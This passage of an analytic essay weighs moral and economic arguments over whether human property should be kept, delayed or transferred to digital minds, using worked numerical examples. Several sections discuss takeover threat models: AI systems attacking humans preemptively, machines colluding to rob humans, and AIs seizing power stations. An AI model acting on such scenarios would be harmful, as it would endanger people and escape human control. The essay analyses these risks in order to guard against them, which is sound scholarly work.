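The two defences also protect different people. A human who owns nothing has no property to feel secure about, but moral uncertainty might still justify giving that person part of the 0.01 per cent. But if humans became too weak to fight, or if digital minds became certain that utilitarianism was correct, Shulman and Bostrom's reasons for sparing human property would be much weaker, while Harsanyi's would still apply as long as people needed security to plan and invest.

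### Minds designed to agree

The bargain would be much easier to maintain if the new digital minds wanted humans to keep their property. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to design the minds that way. Many people would object to parents who edited a child's genes to make it respectful, because the parents would be shaping the child's will without involving the child.

Shulman and Bostrom note two differences between engineering a human child's wishes and designing a digital mind. Programmers may have no natural default, so they have to choose some set of preferences. And an engineered wish might clash with a child's deeper inclinations and cause guilt or frustration, whereas designers might give a digital mind respect for human interests with a "light touch" that left it free to get on with its own life.

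Philosophers have mostly debated the more extreme case of AI servants. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends designing robots that want to serve human ends. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, want AI to be free to explore values other than those its makers impose, and they worry especially about minds built to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that creating a willing servant impairs its autonomy even if it is happy, because everything it wants depends on what someone else wants.

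A mind that respects human property while pursuing its own projects is no more a servant in this sense than a person who leaves a neighbour's garden alone. But Bales also discusses an account by the philosopher Alfred Mele, on which creators wrongly compel a being if they give it desires that it is practically unable to shed. This account would let designers ensure that AIs serve humans to some extent, so long as the AIs also had plenty of desires that they could revise. Owners who want permanent protection, however, need the AIs never to revise their desire to respect property, and can rely on that desire less if the AIs are freer to reconsider it.

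Designing such minds would also change the calculation for a utilitarian who counts preferences, as Harsanyi did. If a newcomer wants humans to keep their farms, giving it a farm frustrates one of its wishes, so it gains less from the transfer. If only pleasure counts, it might gain as much as a newcomer without that wish. In the *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman warn that even informed consent does not reliably protect an AI's interests when somebody has engineered the AI to consent. The newcomers' agreement would therefore be weak evidence that a bargain was fair, though it could make a fair bargain more stable.

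### How much the *Propositions* would leave to humans

The *Propositions* repeat the three policies but go further in saying what humans should get. Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimums, and think the case for each is weaker than for the one before. Everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life. Everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. Existing humanity should control a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, perhaps 10 per cent, spread broadly among people.

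These levels differ widely. A quadrillionth each for eight billion people comes to 0.0008 per cent of the total, less than a tenth of the human share under policy C. The suggested 10 per cent is a thousand times the policy C share. None of the three levels depends on what particular people now own, and a broad distribution might require large transfers from rich humans to poor ones.

Bostrom and Shulman also observe that the vast majority of future resources lie in outer space, where existing property arrangements offer no stable framework. They think a total utilitarian would not care where or when well-being occurs, and so might be content with distant galaxies in the distant future. This greatly reduces the conflict over existing holdings, since newcomers could have nearly everything without taking what people already own. As with Bentham's undiscovered islands, a law made in advance could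 assign the galaxies to newcomers without disappointing anybody. But humans also can't appeal to secure expectations to defend a claim to 10 per cent of the universe, because nobody has planned a life around owning a share of it.

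## Permanent protection or delay: the argument applied to human holdings, 2022 to 2026

Bostrom and Shulman would leave distant galaxies, which nobody owns, to newcomers. Newcomers could also use the houses, farms, shares and power stations on Earth, but these already have owners. Under Harsanyi's test, the best moral code is the one that would do the most good if everybody knew it. One code lets owners keep their holdings for ever, however much newcomers would gain from them. Another transfers the holdings as soon as the newcomers arrive. A compromise is to announce on their arrival that the transfer will take place in 40 years.

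### Three codes over 200 years

Suppose that moving the holdings adds g units of well-being a year, after subtracting the use that the owners lose. If the state takes everything at once, the owners also suffer 300 units of disappointment, and everyone who owns anything afterwards feels a little less safe, which costs 2 units a year from then on. With 40 years' notice, people have time to make other plans. There is then no disappointment, and the lasting fear costs only 1 unit a year once the transfer has happened. These figures are only an illustration. Over 200 years, with later well-being counting as much as earlier well-being, taking the holdings now produces

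200g − 300 − (2 × 200) = 200g − 700

units more than leaving them alone. The announced transfer is in force for 160 years and produces

160(g − 1).

| Net yearly gain (g) | Keep for ever | Take now | Transfer after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −600 | −80 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,300 | 1,440 |
| 100 | 0 | 19,300 | 15,840 |

Permanent protection is best if g is below 1, delay is best if g is between 1 and 13.5, and taking the holdings at once is best if g is above 13.5. Owners therefore can't count even on a delay. At g = 100, waiting 40 years gives up 4,000 units and saves only 540 in disappointment and fear. Five years' notice would do about as well as taking everything at once only if it spared the owners all their disappointment.

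The case for delay is weak even at g = 10. If the fear left by a sudden taking fell after fifty years to the level that follows an announced one, taking now would produce 1,450 units and narrowly beat delay. Japan's high saving rates after its land reform suggest that such fear can fade. Harsanyi's test is even less favourable to owners, because it compares codes as if everyone had always known them and therefore omits the 300 units of disappointment. Without those units, taking now is better than delay whenever g is above 6. The argument protects owners most when it combines Bentham's concern for the plans of living people with Harsanyi's concern for the effects of known rules.

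### How large the gain might be

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. They asked the experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate what share of all digital minds' welfare ten years later would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23 per cent.

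The doubters thought ten years was too short for the necessary breakthroughs, and that companies would earn more from many small, cheap systems. Some suspected that welfare grows more slowly than computing power, and others that "1,000 times a human's welfare" has no clear meaning. Some experts on the other side pointed out that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. They also thought that if such minds existed at all, a few of them would hold most of the welfare, so the outcome might be all or nothing.

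These answers do not show that g would be small. The median expert also expected that, within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would collectively have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. A large number of ordinary newcomers can together have as strong a claim as one utility monster. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Their experts expected public support for full civil rights for digital minds to remain limited after ten years, so a law giving these minds human property seems unlikely that soon, whatever the best code would be.

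### Long lives and long waits

Bentham relied on owners' deaths for the chance to redistribute property. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay on wealth after machines can do all the work, considers a future in which that chance may not come, because owners might control their wealth for many generations or might never die. Family fortunes used to end when somebody squandered them. Heirs who can't earn wages could never recover from that, so Trammell and Patel expect owners to make more use of trusts that stop their descendants from spending quickly. A code that delayed redistribution until such owners died out might therefore never allow it.

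A fixed notice period does not depend on anyone's death, but it is less effective when owners live longer. Many of the owners in the example would have died within 40 years. If all of them instead live to see the transfer, and losing their homes hurts half as much as it would have without warning, their loss is 150 units. At g = 10, the total for the announced transfer then falls to 1,290, just below the total for taking the homes now. If the warning does not reduce the harm at all, delay is best only when g is between about 2.9 and 6. Permanent protection is best below 2.9, so long lives help owners a little when newcomers would gain little, but give the state less reason to make newcomers wait when they would gain more.

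A newcomer that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would experience a 40-year delay as 40,000 years. If g already includes the extra life that such a mind fits into each year, we should not count its speed again. But Shulman and Bostrom also think that economic pressure could lead companies to frequently delete older minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. A mind that will run for a month gains nothing from a transfer in 40 years. A utilitarian can accept this if later minds benefit instead, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind that could live long but faces an early death may have an especially strong claim to resources. Bentham made the destitute an exception to his rule for similar reasons. A code could therefore delay the transfer of human houses but pay immediately to keep some newcomers running.

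Thinking speed also affects how much warning an owner needs. Notice helps because it gives owners time to plan, and a digital owner that thinks a thousand times faster than a human could do 40 years' worth of planning in about two weeks. If the law set notice periods by how long each owner needs, humans would get the longest notice.

### Newcomers with plans and successors

Newcomers form expectations too. Once the law has promised them land in 40 years, they will borrow and plan around that promise, and a human legislature that repealed it in year 39 would disappoint them. If they benefit far more from the land than humans do, their disappointment could also be far greater. Permanent protection avoids this because newcomers who know from the start that they will never own the land do not expect to. But a utilitarian still has to count the benefit they miss by not having it.

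The newcomers may themselves face more capable successors. Suppose that each new kind of mind would gain 10 units a year more from the holdings than the last, that a new kind arrives every ten years, and that each transfer causes 300 units of disappointment. A transfer to one kind would then gain only 100 units before the next arrived, so it would be better to skip that kind. This looks like an argument for leaving everything with humans, but it really shows only that the state should make transfers less often. Suppose that the yearly gain from moving the holdings to the latest kind grows by a units every year, and that the state makes a transfer every S years. The average yearly cost of disappointment and of leaving the holdings in the wrong hands is

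300/S + aS/2,

which is smallest when

S = √(600/a).

The best interval is about 24 years if a is 1 and ten years if a is 6. This calculation leaves out lasting fear, which would probably increase with each transfer. After the third or fourth, very few owners of any kind would build something that took fifty years to pay off. Bentham's warning about endless redivision therefore applies to super-beneficiaries as much as to humans, and super-beneficiaries might be among the strongest supporters of a rule that made holdings secure. But they could also support a rule that protected holdings only after they had received the humans' land.

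### Newcomers who do not exist yet

Once newcomers exist, the dispute about what we owe to possible people no longer matters. But a code that people know in advance can affect who comes into existence, so the dispute matters again.

Harsanyi's use of average utility also makes a difference. Suppose ten humans each have a utility of 10. Adding ten digital minds with a utility of 8 each raises the total from 100 to 180 but lowers the average from 10 to 9, so someone who counts the average would oppose creating them. Adding ten super-beneficiaries with a utility of 100 each raises the average to 55, so the same person would welcome them.

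Harsanyi's chooser imagines an equal chance of being anyone, but this does not settle who is included. If the chooser counts only people who will exist whatever the code, the newcomers' gains are ignored and the best code leaves everything with humans. Once the newcomers arrive, the chooser must count them too, and the best code may then require a transfer to them. A society that chose its code this way would later have reason to break its promise, like a government that promises not to tax savings.

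Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar view, which the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up as the idea that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On this view, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and we may have a duty not to if creating them would harm existing humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version would give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, an implication most people find unacceptable.

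Owners can reach the same conclusion without a moral theory. If they know that their property will go to super-beneficiaries, they have a reason to prevent anyone from creating them. This gives a total utilitarian, who wants super-beneficiaries to exist, a reason to protect human holdings permanently. Suppose that newcomers could produce 1,000 units a year from resources that nobody owns yet and would gain another 100 a year from human holdings. Over 200 years the unowned resources are worth 200,000 units, and taking the human holdings at once adds 19,300. If a code that allowed the taking created a 9 per cent chance that owners would prevent the newcomers from ever existing, the expected loss would outweigh the gain.

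This reason for protection, unlike the owners' distress, becomes stronger as newcomers gain more from unowned resources. But it matters only to someone who thinks it is a loss when happy beings never come into existence. It also disappears once those beings exist, unless the earlier promise still binds those who would then prefer to break it.

### Hong's proposal

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) tries to protect humanity by changing how well-being is added up. He observes that nearly every theory that values only well-being, whether it considers the total, the average or gives priority to the worst off, would support replacing a happy human with ten super-beneficiaries that each have a hundred times as much well-being. Hong adds up well-being separately for humans and for super-beneficiaries, and gives each additional unit less weight the more well-being the group already has.

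Suppose that a group's contribution is the square root of its total well-being, and that super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much from each unit of resources as humans do. If humans receive a share x and super-beneficiaries a share y, the sum to maximise is

√x + √(1000y).

Humans should then get about 0.1 per cent of everything. If super-beneficiaries get 10,000 times as much, the human share is 0.01 per cent, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. With logarithms instead of square roots, each group gets half, because multiplying one group's well-being by 1,000 only adds a constant to the sum.

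Hong acknowledges that his theory depends on how we divide beings into groups. If everyone is a group of one, it becomes an ordinary theory that gives priority to the worst off. It can also favour a handful of royals over a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, because that population has more total welfare.

Harsanyi would have raised a different objection, that Hong's theory can reject an option that is better for everyone it affects. Suppose that humans can have 1.9 units of well-being for certain, or an even chance of 4 units or none, and that they share equally whatever they get. The gamble is worth 2 units on average, so it is better for every human, and it affects nobody else. But the average square root of its outcomes is 1, while the square root of 1.9 is about 1.38. Hong's theory therefore rejects the gamble if the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes,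 as Harsanyi assumed.

Hong's theory also protects humanity as a group rather than current owners. The state could take every farm from its owner and give it to other humans who would benefit as much, and the total benefit to humans would be the same.

### Hanson's argument from the newcomers' own law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) gave a reason for lasting protection that depends on neither human strength nor the robots' kindness. He compared choosing what future robots should be like to choosing a country to live in. Someone who plans to retire abroad has few skills to sell and mainly wants pleasant company, low prices and little risk of theft. It hardly matters to them whether the locals give the right answers in a survey of values. Hanson thinks humans will be like retired people once robots are vastly more capable. Humans could live comfortably on their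 savings if the law that kept the peace among robots also kept the peace between robots and humans.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that people could support many descendants by saving modest amounts now, as long as property rights remain secure. At 4 per cent a year above inflation, £10,000 grows to about £500,000 in a century. Richer newcomers might outbid those descendants for houses with a sea view, but that is much less serious than taking the houses they already own.

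Katja Grace had found this argument unlikely but takes it more seriously in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. If there were only one powerful machine and one human, the machine would gain by robbing the human if the property were worth more than the trouble of taking it. Grace points out that there may be many of each. Law works because a very large group commits to siding with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to persuade a majority to change sides at the same time, and risks punishment for trying. Even a successful plot sets a precedent that gives many of the robbers reason to fear they will be next.

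That fear is an expectation effect of the kind Harsanyi described, but it affects the newcomers. We can estimate how much protection it gives. Let humans hold a share s of all resources, and let newcomers get B units of well-being from the whole. If they take the human share, they gain sB. If the precedent also makes them insecure, and the insecurity costs them a fraction f of the well-being they get from their own holdings, they lose f(1 − s)B. They come out ahead only if

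s > f(1 − s).

B has dropped out, so the newcomers' efficiency at turning resources into well-being makes no difference. If humans hold 0.01 per cent of everything, robbing them is a mistake if the resulting insecurity costs the newcomers 0.01 per cent of their well-being. If humans hold 10 per cent, the insecurity has to cost about 11 per cent. If humans hold 99 per cent, as they might when the newcomers first arrive, no amount of insecurity is enough. Hanson's argument could therefore protect a small human share for a very long time, but not a large one.

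The argument also fails if the newcomers see humans as a special case. Grace warns that a clear line between humans and machines would make it easier for machines to expect one another's support in robbing humans, and would reassure them that the robbery would stop there. Filan (2026) raised the example of Tasmania in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Assadi, who defends an argument like Hanson's. British settlers there took the Aboriginal inhabitants' land while continuing to respect one another's title deeds. Grace proposes blurring the line through many kinds of robots, mixtures of human and machine, trade and friendship between humans and machines, and one legal system for all.

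A single machine more powerful than all the others combined would not need law. One commenter on Hanson's post similarly argued that the law must include effective ways to prevent anyone from centralising power. Hanson's argument is also weaker against taxes than against robbery. West Germany charged owners a levy of half their wealth, and they kept saving and building. Newcomers could perhaps impose a similar levy on human wealth without making one another feel much less safe.

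Others think Hanson aims too low. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that machines that wanted humans to be happy would in principle do far more for them than machines that only traded with them. Another of Hanson's commenters asked why designers who could make robots value obeying the law would not also give them other good values. These are good reasons to want kind machines as well as a common law. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argues that it would be easier and safer for each generation to pay the next to keep certain loyalties than to prove that machines, and every machine they build, will always share our values.

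### Property rights for AI systems

Newcomers who own nothing have little reason to fear a precedent for taking property. Assadi therefore proposes in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems should be able to own property, which would give them a stake in the existing legal system. Companies would then have to persuade the systems they build to hand over part of their wages to cover the cost of training and running them. Assadi thinks this would strengthen the commercial incentive to build systems whose aims are compatible with ours.

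*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) recommends letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. The proposal concerns systems whose goals conflict with ours, whether or not they are conscious. Under present law, companies own such systems and may switch them off, so humans and AI systems each have a reason to strike first. In the paper's model, a side that attacks while the other does nothing gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

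Trade can change this, because each small exchange is worth 3 to each side and can be repeated, whereas an attack ends the relationship. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives later gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. That is true only if the discounting is very light. If each exchange is given over 0.06 per cent less weight than the one before, even endless trade is worth less than 5,000, and attacking is the better choice. A small risk at each exchange that the relationship will end has the same effect. In this model, trade therefore prevents an attack only if it is very frequent or both sides are very patient.

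Even when trade would be better for both sides, each may attack because it expects the other to. A side that thinks the other is equally likely to attack or trade has an expected payoff of 3,000 from attacking. It should trade only if lasting trade is worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 exchanges. This comparison applies risk dominance, a test that Harsanyi developed with the economist Reinhard Selten. Salib and Goldstein think openly granting rights to AI systems would help, because it would show those systems that humans mean to trade. A public rule would then produce security by changing what each side expects of the other, much as Harsanyi thought moral rules do.

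This protects human owners only while humans have something to offer. At first they could sell land and other resources, but after that they would have to sell their work. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable even if machines were better at everything. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but it is cheaper for her to pay someone else $300. Likewise, an AI system short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, to free its chips for more valuable work. But if it is short of energy, which humans also need to live, it may do better to seize the power stations and let humans "starve in the dark". The digital minds in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, which get 120 times as much life from the same energy, would have a strong reason to do this if energy were scarce.

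Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems extensive privacy rights or let them copy or improve themselves freely, for the sake of human safety. They acknowledge that AI welfare may eventually matter morally and that their conclusions do not account for it.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that giving AI systems property and contract rights would lead to better economic outcomes as AI workers spread. If the systems grew rich through work and trade, the human share of all wealth would fall even though nobody took anything from humans. Hanson's argument works best when that share is small, so human holdings might become safer as the share shrank.

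### Taxing capital after automation

Humans who own very little could also gain a great deal from existing holdings, and they may claim those holdings before any digital mind does. Trammell and Patel argue that a shortage of workers has naturally limited inequality. Each extra machine is less useful when there are too few workers to operate it, so as owners accumulate machines, the return on capital falls and wages rise. Once machines can do all the work, they argue, this no longer happens, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

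About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent own no shares. Many others own little besides an ordinary house, which contributes nothing to an economy run by robots. Permanent protection would therefore leave most people with very little of the new wealth. Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

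Such a tax would change the balance of Harsanyi's incentive effects. Society would no longer need to reward hard work and enterprise, since machines would provide both. Saving would matter more, because an economy of self-reproducing machines grows faster when owners reinvest more of their income. If capital earns 20 per cent a year and owners reinvest 80 per cent of that, the economy grows by 16 per cent a year. If a tax leads them to reinvest only 60 per cent, it grows by 12 per cent, and after fifty years it is about a sixth of the size it would have been. That is a serious loss for newcomers who would benefit from resources later.

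Trammell and Patel think taxing large inheritances would probably do less to discourage saving, because people usually care more about their own future spending than their heirs'. About half of what people leave is money they did not live long enough to spend. But an inheritance tax raises no money if owners stop dying.

Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, explains why it is hard to choose a tax rate on capital. A theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz implies that the best rate is zero before anyone has saved or become richer than anyone else. Once everyone has finished saving, a tax can no longer discourage them, so that reason for a low rate disappears. Legislatures always act between these two points, when some wealth already exists and people have yet to save the rest. A transfer announced 40 years in advance treats nearly all wealth as if people had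 yet to decide whether to save it, so it disrupts expectations less than a sudden levy but gives owners more time to react.

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) criticizes Trammell and Patel, whose argument combines several separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax on capital. The last question matters for any transfer to newcomers because, if a tax leads owners to build fewer machines, the people and minds who would have used them bear part of the cost.

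Owners can also move their capital, and Trammell and Patel think that automation will make this easier. An investor with equal amounts in two countries could respond to a tax rise in one by reinvesting all returns in the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the amount in the second country would be twice the amount left in the first after a little over eight years. If capital earns 100 per cent, this would take less than a year. Owners could put robot factories almost anywhere, including international waters and outer space. Forty years' notice would give them ample time to move nearly everything out of reach except land and other natural resources, which currently account for only about 5 per cent of the world's income.
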